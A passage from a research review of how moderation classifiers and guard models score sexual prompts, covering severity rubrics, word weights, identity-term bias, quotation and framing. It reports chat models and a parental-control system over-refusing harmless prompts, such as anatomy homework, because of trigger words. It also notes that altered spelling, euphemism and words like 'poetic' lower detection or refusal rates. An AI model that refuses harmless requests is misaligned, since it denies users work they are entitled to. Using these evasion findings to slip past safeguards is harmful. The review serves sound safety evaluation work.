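The numbers are invented, but accepting either condition can raise the share of toxic labels and cannot lower it. The married couple's love scene might therefore get a moderate toxicity score even though it is polite.

Hartmann and colleagues also doubt that toxic comments reliably drive people away. They cite an experiment, published by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues in 2025, in which removing toxic content from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there. The same content can repel some readers and attract others, and this is at least as likely for sexual content as for insults.

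### OpenAI's sexual subcategories

OpenAI's researchers made finer distinctions in their labels than the endpoint makes in its scores. Markov and colleagues divide sexual content into four subcategories:

- **S3:** sexual content involving minors.
- **S2:** depictions of sexual activities that could be illegal in real life, judged mostly by US law.
- **S1:** erotic content that doesn't depict illegal activities.
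- **S0:** non-erotic or contextualized sexual content, such as medical or sex education material.

"A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World," OpenAI's paper on its moderation classifier, divides sexual content into four categories. It treats S0, non-erotic or contextualized content such as sex education, as acceptable. It treats the other three as undesired: S1 (erotic content that depicts nothing illegal), S2 (content depicting acts that could be illegal, such as sexual violence) and S3 (sexual content involving minors). Only S3 has its own score, and that is still true of OpenAI's current moderation endpoint.

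An ideal classifier would therefore score both lawful erotica (S1) and a depiction of sexual assault (S2) near 1, because both fully belong to the category. Any difference between their scores would come from how easily the classifier recognizes each text as sexual, which has little to do with harm. An explicit story about a consenting couple could easily score higher than a more mildly worded story about an assault.

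Markov and colleagues consider it critical to distinguish degrees of severity, and they found that subcategories greatly reduced disagreement among annotators. The S1 and S2 labels may have improved the training data, but developers who use the endpoint can't see the distinction.

### BingoGuard's severity levels

*BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) measures severity more directly by defining levels of it. Its rubrics cover eleven topics, including sexual content and sex-related crime. Level 0 is safe, and levels 1 to 4 run from low to extreme risk. The levels depend on seven considerations, such as whether a text is educational or malicious, whether it discusses, instructs or endorses, and how graphic it is.

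The rubrics are written for rating chatbot responses rather than prompts, but we can place a prompt on the scale by rating the response that a fully compliant chatbot would give. The table shows these ratings for four prompts about adults, along with the OpenAI subcategory that each response would probably belong to. We inferred the ratings from the rubrics, and they are not Yin and colleagues' own.

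| Level | Examples from the rubric | Prompt | OpenAI subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low risk) | Statistics, reproductive anatomy, education about sexual wellness | A question about how contraception works | S0 |
| 2 (risk) | General, non-graphic advice; art or literature with brief, non-explicit nudity | A request for general advice about a sexual problem | S0 |
| 3 (high risk) | Sexual fantasies, soft-core detail, descriptions of the sex industry | A request for a mildly erotic story about two adults | S1 |
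| 4 (extreme risk) | Hard-core detail, sexual violence, promotion of illegal sex work | A request for a fully explicit story about two consenting adults | S1 |

The rubric describes level 1 content as harmless even for children, yet only level 0 counts as safe. An educational answer about contraception would therefore fall in the lowest unsafe level, whereas OpenAI excludes sex education from its sexual category. Condom advertisements are at level 3, two levels above educational resources on the same subject.

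Level 3 also includes descriptions of the professional sex industry, even without sex scenes. A factual answer to the logged question about an adult film performer might therefore count as high risk, and its score of 0.36 might seem too low rather than a false alarm.

Level 4 of the rubric for sexual content includes both hard-core erotica, which can be lawful, and graphic depictions of sexual enslavement. At this end of the scale, the rubric mainly measures explicitness, and it separates lawful erotica from abuse no better than OpenAI's score does. The rubric for sex-related crime also puts sexual abuse of children at level 4. The logged request for a sexual story involving a minor would therefore get the same number as a request for an explicit story about consenting adults, and the two scores would differ only in topic.

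Under the guidelines, annotators rate a response with several plausible readings by the least harmful one. If the same rule were applied to prompts, a short follow-up that only makes sense with the earlier messages would get a low level. A careful human rater who saw only the follow-up could make the same mistake as a classifier.

Yin and colleagues also tested whether a guard model's probability of "unsafe" correlates with these severity levels. The correlation was weak across 988 responses that experts had labeled for severity, and the models tended to be overconfident about less severe responses. The test covered all eleven topics, so the correlation for sexual content alone could differ. But the result agrees with what Ding and colleagues found for prompts.

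### Image prompts with low toxicity scores

Prompts for image generators provide the clearest measurement of how far toxicity differs from sexual content. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) compiled Inappropriate Image Prompts, a collection of 4,703 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. They searched a public gallery using 26 keywords and phrases, including "nudity" and "sexual acts", that covered seven kinds of inappropriate content, and took the prompts behind the top 250 images for each search term.

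The researchers then generated ten images from each prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ran two classifiers, Q16 and NudeNet, on them. Q16 detects a wide range of inappropriate content. NudeNet detects nudity, but the researchers counted only exposed genitalia. They classed an image as inappropriate if either classifier flagged it.

Perspective rated only 1.5% of the prompts, about 70, as toxic. Yet 39% of all the images were inappropriate, and the figure was 35% for prompts in the sexual category. Schramowski and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a prompt's toxicity and the share of inappropriate images it produced.

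The image classifiers had false positives. Schramowski and colleagues estimate the false positive rate from the images that remained flagged under their strongest safety setting, which was about 6% for the sexual category. If f is the false positive rate, q is the share of images flagged, and the classifiers missed nothing, the true share t satisfies q = t + (1 − t)f, so

t = (q − f) / (1 − f) = (0.35 − 0.06) / (1 − 0.06) ≈ 0.31

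About 31% of the images would still be inappropriate, so false positives don't explain the gap.

The comparison has other limits. The 1.5% is a share of prompts in all seven categories, while the 35% is a share of images in one category. The researchers chose the prompts by searching for inappropriate images, so the figures don't describe typical image prompts. They report Perspective's toxicity score but not its sexually explicit score, which might have identified many more of the sexual prompts.

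Some of the sexual content also came from the image generator rather than the prompt. In another experiment, Schramowski and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with the name of a country's people followed by the word "body", and made 100 images for each of 50 countries. On average, 35% of the images showed explicit nudity, but for Japan the figure was over 75%. The prompts differed only in nationality, and none asked for nudity. The researchers attribute the difference to the training data, in which 90% of the 100 images closest to the Japanese prompt were explicit, compared with an average of 22% across the countries.

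Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered sexual images out of the training data, produced inappropriate images from the same sexual prompts 29% of the time. A text classifier can't predict such differences between image models from the prompt alone. The prompts may not have been rude, as Perspective's toxicity scores indicated, but those scores poorly predicted what images the prompts would produce.

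### Policies written into the prompt

Guard models offer a way around fixed definitions, because developers can put their own policy in the prompt. ShieldGemma checks a message against one policy at a time and answers "Yes" or "No". If P(Yes) and P(No) are its probabilities for those two words, the score is

p = (P(Yes)^(1/T) + α) / (P(Yes)^(1/T) + P(No)^(1/T) + 2α)

Developers can set T and α, and raising either one pulls the score toward 0.5. For example, if P(Yes) is 0.8 and P(No) is 0.2, the score is 0.8 with the settings used in Google's published tests (T = 1 and α = 0), but raising α to 0.5 lowers it to 0.65. The policy also affects the score, because the model calculates P(Yes) and P(No) from the entire prompt, which includes the policy. Adding an exception for medical terms could therefore lower the score of the same anatomy question.

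An explicit policy lets others see what a score is supposed to measure, but it also makes scores harder to compare because two developers can use the same guard model with different policies. *ShieldGemma* lists inconsistent definitions of the same type of harm as an obstacle to comparing classifiers, and it uses OpenAI's definitions for its evaluation on OpenAI's test set. Meta leaves competing models out of its evaluation of Llama Guard 4 because those models follow different policies.

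The effect of a definition's wording also depends on how much of the policy a developer includes in the prompt. With Llama Guard 4, a developer can supply the name "Sexual Content" alone, Meta's 21-word description, or a custom description. If the prompt has only the name, the model relies on the definition it learned in training. Adding examples to the prompt can also help. *Llama Guard* (2023) reports that the original model performed about as well as OpenAI's classifier on OpenAI's test set without examples, and better with them.

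#### A test on social media posts

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) measured how policy wording affected the labels that several general-purpose models gave to 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. The models received different amounts of policy text, from short definitions of each label to a full policy of about 3,000 words. The results are only indirect evidence about sexual prompts, because the posts included images and covered many kinds of harm, and the models returned labels rather than scores.

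Detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged, bringing it closer to the share that human annotators flagged. Yet 95–96% of each model's decisions stayed the same, because most posts are harmless. For example, a model that flags 8% of posts with a short policy and 4% with a detailed one halves its flagging rate by changing only 4% of its decisions. Most of the changes would affect borderline posts, and many sexual prompts are borderline.

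Models given identical instructions also labelled sexual content differently. When Google's Gemma 4 labelled a post "sexual" or "figurative" (a label for artistic depictions), Alibaba's Qwen3.5 often labelled it "porn". Majumdar and colleagues asked the models to cite the rules behind their decisions and found that they relied on different parts of the same policy. A written policy narrows the range of reasonable answers, but models still interpret it differently.

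Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14 on a random sample of posts, compared with 0.44 for the general-purpose model it was built from. The full policy helped little and didn't close the gap. Llama Guard's safety training seems to have made it less responsive to new definitions. A developer who adds an exception for medical or literary text to its prompt should check on real examples that the verdicts change.

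## How particular words raise or lower the score

Toxicity classifiers other than guard models learn from labelled examples and aren't given a definition of the category they score. A word that occurs mostly in toxic examples therefore predicts the label well by itself. A classifier can then give a high score to a harmless question that contains the word and a low score to a harmful request that doesn't.

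### Learned weights

The simplest kind of text classifier gives each word a fixed weight. It adds up the weights of the words in a text, plus a constant called the bias, to get the raw value z, which the logistic function turns into a score. Suppose a classifier for sexual content has a bias of −3.0 and these weights, all of them invented:

- a strong sexual term: +2.5
- a milder sexual term: +1.2
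- "story": −0.8
- every other word: 0

"Story" could get a negative weight if most of the training texts that contain it are harmless.

A harmless question with the strong term has z = −3.0 + 2.5 = −0.5, which gives a score of 0.38. A request for a sexual story that uses only the milder term has z = −3.0 + 1.2 − 0.8 = −2.6, which gives 0.07. The second prompt should score higher because it asks for sexual content and the first doesn't, but the scores can come out in the wrong order even if each weight is a fair summary of the training data.

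Now add another word, worth +1.5, to both prompts:

| Prompt | z before | Score before | z after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless question | −0.5 | 0.38 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Story request | −2.6 | 0.07 | −1.1 | 0.25 |

The word adds the same amount to z in both prompts, but it raises the question's score by 0.35 and the story request's by only 0.18, because the question starts nearer the middle of the curve. At a threshold of 0.5, the word would get the question flagged but not the story request. Anyone comparing a word's effect across prompts should therefore convert the scores back to z first.

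The weights reflect how often words occur in toxic and non-toxic texts. If words occurred independently of each other within each group, the best weight for a word would be

w = ln(share of toxic texts with the word / share of non-toxic texts with the word)

A word with a weight of +2.5 is about 12 times as common in toxic texts as in non-toxic ones. The formula does not account for how the word is used in the sentence.

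### Words in context

Most current classifiers are transformers, neural networks that take each word's context into account. A transformer has no fixed weight for a word, so the same word can add a lot to z in one text and very little in another.

Four versions of a prompt are enough to measure this: one with words A and B, one with only A, one with only B, and one with neither. The interaction between the two words is

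I = z(A and B) − z(A) − z(B) + z(neither)

With fixed weights, I is always zero. Suppose instead that a transformer gives z = −3.0 to the prompt with neither word, −0.5 with a strong sexual term, −3.4 with a medical word, and −2.2 with both. The sexual term adds 2.5 on its own but only 1.2 next to the medical word, so I = −1.3. The prompt with both words scores 0.10, compared with 0.29 under fixed weights.

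A transformer can learn to give a text with a sexual term a lower score when it also contains a medical word, but only if the training data has enough examples. If almost every training text with the sexual term is toxic, a model that ignores the medical word makes few mistakes, so training barely corrects it.

### Identity terms in Wikipedia comments

Jigsaw researchers Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) report in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* that an early toxicity classifier gave unreasonably high scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". They traced this to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, in which certain identity terms appeared disproportionately in toxic comments.

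The first two columns of figures below are theirs. The last column follows from Bayes' rule if 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in their test set from the same source.

| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Share of comments with the term that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
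| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

More than half of the comments with the word "gay" were toxic, compared with about one in ten overall. The formula for w gives the word a weight of roughly +2.5, about the same as the strong sexual term in the invented example. The classifier was a convolutional neural network, which can take neighbouring words into account, but Dixon and colleagues argue that it still overgeneralized because the data contained too few harmless uses of words like "gay".

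To correct this, they added 4,620 Wikipedia passages that used the affected terms harmlessly, which increased the training data by less than 4%. They chose the passages so that each term was no more common in toxic comments than in others. They balanced short and long texts separately because toxic comments tend to be shorter. As a control, they trained another model with 4,620 random passages.

To test the models, they put identity terms into templates such as "I am a <identity> person, ask me anything", which produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They calculated the false positive rate for each term and added up how far each was from the overall rate. The total fell from 74.13 to 52.94 with the chosen passages and rose slightly to 77.72 with the random ones. There were only 51 terms, so these totals presumably cover all ten training runs of each model, which would mean the average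 gap fell from about 15 percentage points to 10. The change barely affected overall quality, and the model still ranked a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one about 96% of the time.

Several of these terms name sexual orientations, but Dixon and colleagues didn't test sexual vocabulary. Rebalancing would probably be harder for sexual vocabulary because encyclopedia articles contain plenty of clinical terms but little of the slang people use in sexual prompts. Developers would have to find harmless examples of that slang elsewhere.

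### Profanity and slurs

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, tested whether hate speech classifiers can distinguish harmful from harmless uses of the same strong words. They wrote 3,728 short test cases, and five annotators checked each label. They tested two BERT transformer models, which they had trained on different sets of tweets, and two commercial classifiers, Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. For Perspective, they used the identity attack score with a threshold of 0.5. The table shows the percentage of cases each classifier got right in four of the 29 tests.

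| Test | BERT, first set | BERT, second set | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless profanity | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Slurs that a group has reclaimed for itself | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Hateful slurs | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Negated hate, such as "No [group] deserves to die" | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |

The classifiers handled harmless profanity almost perfectly, so they didn't flag every strong word. The training labels may explain this for the BERT models. Röttger and colleagues counted offensive but not hateful tweets as non-hateful, so their training data included many examples of swearing without hate.

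All four classifiers flagged reclaimed slurs at least as often as hateful slurs, and SiftNinja flagged 82% of the reclaimed uses but only 50% of the hateful ones. This comparison is rough because the two tests may contain different mixes of slurs. The word itself also made a big difference. Perspective misclassified all 51 cases that used one of three reclaimed slurs, but it classified 11 of the 15 cases with "bitch" correctly.

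The results for negation show that a transformer doesn't necessarily use the context available to it. Both BERT models flagged most of the sentences that reject violence against a group, presumably because the rest of each sentence looks like a threat. SiftNinja did well on these sentences only because it rarely flagged anything, and it missed 91% of the hateful cases.

None of the test cases are sexual prompts, and a good result for profanity on a hate score doesn't imply a good result on a toxicity score. Unitary warns in Detoxify's documentation, which Hartmann and colleagues quote, that the model scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". A user who swears while asking an ordinary question about sex could therefore get a high score. Chatbots seldom swear unless a user asks them to, which may help explain why Detoxify flagged more user turns than OpenAI's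 endpoint in the chatbot logs but fewer chatbot turns.

#### Drag performers' tweets

Toxicity scores can be especially misleading for communities that use insults affectionately. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) ran Perspective on tweets by prominent drag queens in the United States. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts had higher toxicity scores than those of white nationalists. Reading the tweets, the researchers found that Perspective often failed to account for the different meanings that conventionally offensive words can have in LGBTQ speech.

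*Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance* (Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues, 2022) cites a drag performer's tweet about another performer, "So proud of this bitch," as an example of mock impoliteness, in which the context cancels the insult. Drag performers use mock impoliteness to bond and to prepare each other for hostility from outsiders. Their insults often refer to sexual behaviour, so these tweets are closer to sexual vocabulary than most of the other evidence, though they aren't requests to a chatbot.

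A classifier would need more information than whether both people welcome the insult. Díaz and colleagues point out that two homophobic people could also enjoy exchanging slurs, and they don't think consent makes that harmless. Information about who is speaking, and about whom, would help distinguish the two cases, but Perspective doesn't receive it.

### Harmful text in low-scoring words

A word has little effect on the score if it is rare in the training data, or if it is common but occurs mostly in harmless texts. For example, clinical terms are common in medical and educational writing, and many euphemisms are everyday words with an innocent primary meaning. A harmful sexual request made up of such words could get a low score, even though a human reader would understand it immediately.

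The largest score gap in published examples involves a word in another language. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) compares Perspective's toxicity scores for pairs of sentences that differ in a word or phrase. The last column converts these scores to raw values, assuming that Jigsaw's normalization roughly preserves the gaps between them.

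| Lower-scoring wording | Score | Higher-scoring wording | Score | Difference in z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Californian" | 0.17 | "Tamilian" | 0.74 | 2.6 |
| "people" | 0.36 | "muslims" | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| "presstitutes" | 0.18 | "prostitutes in the press" | 0.71 | 2.4 |
| A strong Hindi insult | 0.10 | The equivalent English insult | 0.97 | 5.7 |

In the first two pairs, Perspective wrongly flagged identity terms. In the last two, it missed an insult that it detected in more familiar words. "Presstitutes" is an Indian insult for journalists that blends "press" and "prostitutes". The Hindi insult appeared in an otherwise English sentence, as it often does on Indian social media. Jigsaw has since released a new model, so today's scores may differ.

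Nogara and colleagues found that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than its English translation, and that moderators using the scores would remove four times as many tweets in German on average. Researchers who translate sexual prompts therefore can't assume the scores will move in a particular direction.

#### A word-swap test with some sexual terms

Ghosh and colleagues also tested many words systematically. They analysed 73 million tweets from seven countries and collected terms that were unusually common in the tweets that Perspective scored as toxic. They then put each term into 33 template sentences, such as "I am going to the movies with a person", in place of the word "person". Finally, they grouped the terms by their effect on the scores. The groups for India include some sexual and related terms:

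| Effect on the scores | Examples |
|---|---|
| Raised every sentence to a very high score | "prostitutes", "pedophile", "pervert" |
| Raised scores, mostly in the middle of the range | "sexy" |
| Raised lower scores but had little effect on higher ones | "sexual" |
| Had hardly any effect | "child", "wife", "abuse" |

Perspective was right to treat "child" as neutral in a sentence about going to the movies, but in a request for sexual content it may be the most important word. A classifier that gives each word a fixed weight cannot handle both cases, because any weight large enough to raise the score of the sexual request would also raise the scores of harmless sentences about children. To handle both, a classifier has to learn an interaction between "child" and the sexual terms. The templates contain no sexual requests, so they don't show whether Perspective had learned this interaction.

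People from each country then rated how offensive the words were. The group containing "sexy", "muslim" and "feminist" had changed Perspective's scores, but Indian raters considered those words about as inoffensive as "wife". Their ratings for this group didn't differ significantly from their ratings for the group that hardly affected the scores.

#### Implicit hostility and altered spelling

Harmful English text can also get a low score if it contains no strong words. Strathern and Pfeffer (2022), in *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny*, studied 5,000 widely shared tweets that mentioned the actress Amber Heard. They labelled the tweets for eleven kinds of misogyny, including sarcasm, accusations and attacks on her credibility, and compared the labels with Perspective's scores. Perspective missed much of the misogyny, especially in tweets without expletives. These tweets are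 hostile comments about a woman, not sexual requests, but a coercive sexual request can also lack strong words.

Changing a word's spelling can also reduce its effect on the score. In tests by Röttger and colleagues, Perspective detected all the directly worded threats, but only 68% of hateful sentences with digits in place of letters and 74% of those with spaces inserted between letters. Jigsaw's later byte-based model addresses this weakness.

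### Single words and refusals in chat models

Guard models are language models, so tests of how chat models react to single words are relevant to them. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested eight chat models. They took harmless prompts that each model had refused and replaced one word with a synonym. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most 2 points.

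Researchers appended each of 71,583 words to 48 harmless prompts that one of their models tended to refuse, and measured how far each word shifted the model's internal state in the direction associated with refusal. Sexual terms, slurs and terms for violent crime caused the largest shifts, ahead of words for weapons and hacking.

A repeat of the scan used prompts that the model almost never refused. Appending its ten highest-ranking words to 20 other harmless prompts raised refusals by 37 percentage points compared with neutral words. These refusals weren't necessarily mistakes. In 98.6% of them, the model treated the added word as part of the request, and an explicit term at the end of an ordinary request could change what the user seems to want. The synonym test is stronger evidence that the model relies on particular words, because the meaning of the prompt stayed the same.

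Words at the other end of the ranking, such as "poetic" and "whimsical", made refusals less likely. Ten of them lowered the refusal rate for harmful prompts by 19 points on average. Zhang and colleagues had also picked 24 words of six types, including educational, professional and fictional terms, that they expected to lower refusals, but none of the types clearly did. The −0.8 for "story" in the invented example is the same kind of guess, and a real classifier might have learned a different value.

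Zhang and colleagues also measured how far one model departs from giving each word a fixed weight. They appended 24 pairs of words, one harmful and one neutral, to 96 prompts and compared the model's internal states. If the weights were fixed, a given pair would cause the same shift in every prompt. Only about 45% of the shift, measured by its squared size, was the same across prompts, and the other 55% depended on the prompt. For example, "bomb" ranked at the 97th percentile in the scan with prompts that the model tended to refuse, but only at the 70th in the scan with prompts that it normally answered.

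The rankings also differed between models. The other seven models' rankings had rank correlations of 0.36 to 0.76 with the first model's, where 1 would mean an identical order. Two guard models could disagree about a prompt because the same word affects their scores differently.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test any guard models, and a model trained only to classify text might rely on single words more or less than a chat model does. Developers with access to a guard model's weights could check this by removing or replacing one word at a time and recording how much the difference between the logits for "unsafe" and "safe" changes.

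### When reliance on words is useful

Sexual terms are informative on average, so a classifier that ignored them would be much worse at recognizing sexual content. On a news site where explicit comments are rare and usually unwelcome, a filter that gives explicit words high scores will catch many of those comments. Its false alarms do little damage if a moderator reviews each flagged comment before removing it.

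The same filter can fail badly where people use sexual words for other reasons. Suppose a term occurs in 20% of unwelcome messages and 0.5% of other messages on a general forum. The formula gives it a weight of ln(40), or about 3.7. On a sexual health service, the term might occur in 20% of both kinds of messages, so the correct weight would be zero. A classifier trained on the forum would still add 3.7 to z whenever the term appears, raising a harmless message's score from 0.05 to 0.68.

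A classifier can also be accurate on average while its errors fall mostly on the same people. Hartmann and colleagues argue that filtering a language model's training data with Perspective disproportionately removes African-American English, LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs, and leaves the model worse at understanding the communities that use this language. A developer who evaluates the model with Perspective won't notice the loss, because the evaluation has the same errors.

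Relying on particular words is least useful for comparing sexual prompts with each other, because most of them contain explicit terms and the most explicit prompt isn't necessarily the most harmful. Giving these terms less weight doesn't solve the problem. If the strong term in the invented example had a weight of zero, the harmless question would correctly score lower (0.05) than the story request (0.07), but the classifier would also give 0.05 to an explicit request whose only sexual word was the strong term.

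## How framing, intent and conversation affect the score

People can ask about the same sexual topic to look after their health, teach a class or harass someone, often in similar words. A human reviewer would treat these requests differently after considering who is asking, why, and what came earlier in the conversation. A toxicity classifier usually receives only the latest message and has to infer the rest from its wording.

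### One topic in five settings

Sexual arousal could be the subject of all five prompts in this table. Everyone involved is an adult.

| Prompt | What a human judge would weigh | What the text gives a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| A medical question about loss of arousal | Whether the person wants help with a health problem | Anatomical terms, symptoms, the form of a question |
| A lesson plan for nursing students | Whether the detail suits the lesson | Words such as "lesson" and "students", but no proof that a class exists |
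| A scene in a novel | How explicit the scene is and whether the characters consent | The request, but not the scene the chatbot will write |
| A quoted message that a moderator wants checked | Who wrote the message and what the moderator will do with it | Sexual words, quotation marks, an instruction to classify |
| A message to a colleague who has asked the sender to stop | The colleague's refusal | The sexual words, and the refusal only if the sender mentions it |

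The last prompt is the only clearly harmful one, but it could have the mildest wording. A user who asks a chatbot to make a message "more romantic" has little reason to mention that the recipient doesn't want it.

Some newer tests place sexual topics in different contexts. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, uses a health curriculum, therapy sessions, a literary scene between adults and a platform's content policy.

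#### Framing that changes the request

Some framings change what the user is asking for, but others don't. One way to tell them apart is to compare the responses that would satisfy the prompt with and without the framing. "Explain arousal to nursing students" requires an explanation of physiology, while "write an arousing scene" requires erotica, so their sexual-content scores should differ. Adding "for my novel" to the second prompt doesn't change the scene, so the score should stay the same.

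Whether framing should change a score also depends on the category. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a sexually aggressive message, either for a character in a novel or to send to a real colleague. The chatbot could write the same message in both cases, so the sexual-content scores should match. But only the message to the colleague would harass a real person, so the harassment scores should differ. Fictional framing shouldn't lower the score for sexual content involving minors, because OpenAI's definition of that category makes no exception for fiction.

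Framing can change a chat model's behaviour a lot. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) describes 40,800 tests of six models on 400 books, half of which people had challenged in the United States. The models declined to discuss the challenged books in only 0.07% of cases, but they used cautionary language 8 to 15 percentage points more often for those books than for the others. Sexual content was the strongest signal. Prompt framing alone shifted the gap between the two groups by up to 19 points.

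These results concern warnings, not classifier scores. Part of the shift could be appropriate, since a parent choosing a book for a child may want a warning that a literature student doesn't need.

### Sexual words in quotations

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "The message is obscene" uses the word "obscene", while "'Obscene' has seven letters" mentions it. A moderator who pastes a sexual message into a prompt and asks whether it breaks the rules is mentioning its words. A classifier that relies on those words may score the prompt as if the moderator had written the message.

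In the chatbot logs, Schneider and colleagues found a user who had told a chatbot to act as a toxicity detector and rate two abusive messages, one of them sexual, from 0 to 9. OpenAI's endpoint scored the prompt as toxic, which the researchers counted as an error because the user had included the abuse only to have it rated. The quoted messages may not have been the only cause, since the user's instructions also mentioned racist violence to explain what deserved a 9.

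The requested task matters as much as whether the text is quoted. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) recommends that test items with quoted text specify who said it, whether the model may reproduce it, and whether the user wants it classified, reported, translated, summarized or carried out. A classifier that ignored all quoted text would miss a request to translate a sexual message, which produces another sexual message rather than just a label.

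Written policies can also classify moderation work as risky. Yin and colleagues' severity rubric places the intent to create a blocklist for sexual content at level 2, one level above educational resources about sexual wellness. A blocklist contains many sexual terms, but its purpose is to block them.

#### A test with hate speech

The best measurements of this problem come from research on hate speech. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) paired hateful statements with expert-written replies that counter them. The replies often repeat a few words from the statement to reject it. A good classifier should flag the statement but not the reply.

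| Classifier | Replies wrongly flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, toxicity | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| Perspective, insult | 4.4% | 61.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |

Perspective's insult score wrongly flagged the fewest replies, but only because it flagged few replies at all. GPT-4 wrongly flagged fewer replies than Perspective's toxicity score and missed fewer that should have been flagged, though the margins of error are roughly 4 to 10 percentage points.

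Gligorić and colleagues also asked the language models whether each text used or mentioned the harmful words. Across hate speech and misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of replies when it had answered this question incorrectly, compared with 4.5% when it had answered correctly. Confusing mention with use may cause the false alarms, or some replies may be harder to classify in every respect. Prompts that taught the models the distinction reduced the errors, which supports the first explanation.

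Quotation doesn't explain every high score. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) reports high toxicity in replies that opposed hate speech. The researchers removed block quotes from the replies and replaced common slurs with "person", but the average toxicity stayed much the same. Few of the replies repeated hateful language, and people who oppose hate can be rude. Quoted text should have a larger effect on the scores of moderation prompts, which nearly always contain the text the moderator wants checked.

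Guard models could have the same weakness. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares the verdicts of three guard models with those of a word blocklist and reports kappas of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.50. The two higher kappas are about the same as the one between Detoxify and OpenAI's endpoint in WildChat. This doesn't prove that the guard models rely on single words, because blocklisted words often do appear in harmful text.

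### Sex education and health questions

Sex education uses many sexual words for a harmless purpose. George and Surdeanu (2023), in *It's not Sexually Suggestive; It's Educative*, tested whether a model can distinguish sex education from suggestive content. They collected 1,000 TikTok videos: 200 educational, 200 sexually suggestive and 600 neither. They trained one model on transcripts of the audio and another on the video frames. The table gives F1 scores on 200 test videos.

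| Category | Transcripts | Transcripts, excluding silent videos | Video frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educational | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Suggestive | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Neither | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

The transcript model classified no educational videos as suggestive and no suggestive videos as educational. However, it may have separated them by length, since the median educational transcript had about 172 words and the median suggestive one had 14. The test set also contained only 40 videos of each kind.

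The model mostly had trouble telling suggestive videos from ordinary ones. George and Surdeanu examined 54 errors and found that in half of them the audio, such as a popular song, had no words typical of the video's category. Some of the other videos relied on euphemism or tone of voice. A suggestive chatbot prompt can also be short and contain no sexual words.

#### Pregnancy questions and homework

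*RELIANCE* (Balloli, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested three moderation models on 56 questions about pregnancy and the period after birth, and on transcripts of TikTok videos that came up in searches for those questions. OpenAI's current endpoint flagged 3.57% of these inputs, equivalent to 2 of the 56 questions. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma flagged none.

One flagged question asked how much kicking a pregnant woman should feel, and the endpoint categorized it as violence. "Kicking" often describes an attack, and the model apparently gave too little weight to "pregnant". Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.2% of the chatbot responses, mostly as specialized advice, although nearly every response to a medical question contains such advice. These error rates are low, but they may not carry over to questions about sex itself, because pregnancy questions rarely contain explicit terms.

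*Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (2026) reports that the system blocked anatomy homework and historical analysis that quoted slurs. Overblocking was worst when an educational prompt contained keywords associated with a restricted category. The system also let through some borderline sexualized content that avoided explicit terms. Relying too heavily on particular words would produce both errors, but the study tested the whole product, including the chatbot's own refusals, so a classifier may not be the cause.

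### Harm described in non-sexual words

A sexual text is often harmful because of words that aren't themselves sexual, such as those that give someone's age, describe a family relationship or record a refusal. These words can come several paragraphs before any sexual content. *Towards Harmful Erotic Content Detection through Coreference-Driven Contextual Analysis* (Okulska and Wiśnios, 2023) examines this problem in Polish erotic stories. Professional moderators had classified a story as harmful if it involved minors, incest, or young people in relationships with large differences in age and authority.

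Their system works in three steps:

1. A RoBERTa model, trained on about 28,000 sentences, decides whether each sentence in the story is sexual.
2. A coreference model links all the expressions that refer to the same person, such as a name, "he" and "the teacher".
3. A set of rules checks whether anyone in a sexual sentence is linked to a warning sign elsewhere, such as an age under 18 or one of 103 nouns for people, mostly relatives, teachers and young people.

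For comparison, they built a version that searched for the same warning signs only within the sexual sentences. They also trained RoBERTa and Longformer, a model designed for long texts, to classify whole stories without any rules. The test set had 164 new stories, 34 of them harmful. The last two columns of the table are approximate counts calculated from the reported recall and precision.

| Method | Recall | Precision | Harmful stories found | False alarms |
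|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs in sexual sentences only | 14% | 100% | 5 | 0 |
| Warning signs linked by coreference | 80% | 70.5% | 27 | 11 |
| RoBERTa, longer training | 70.5% | 65% | 24 | 13 |
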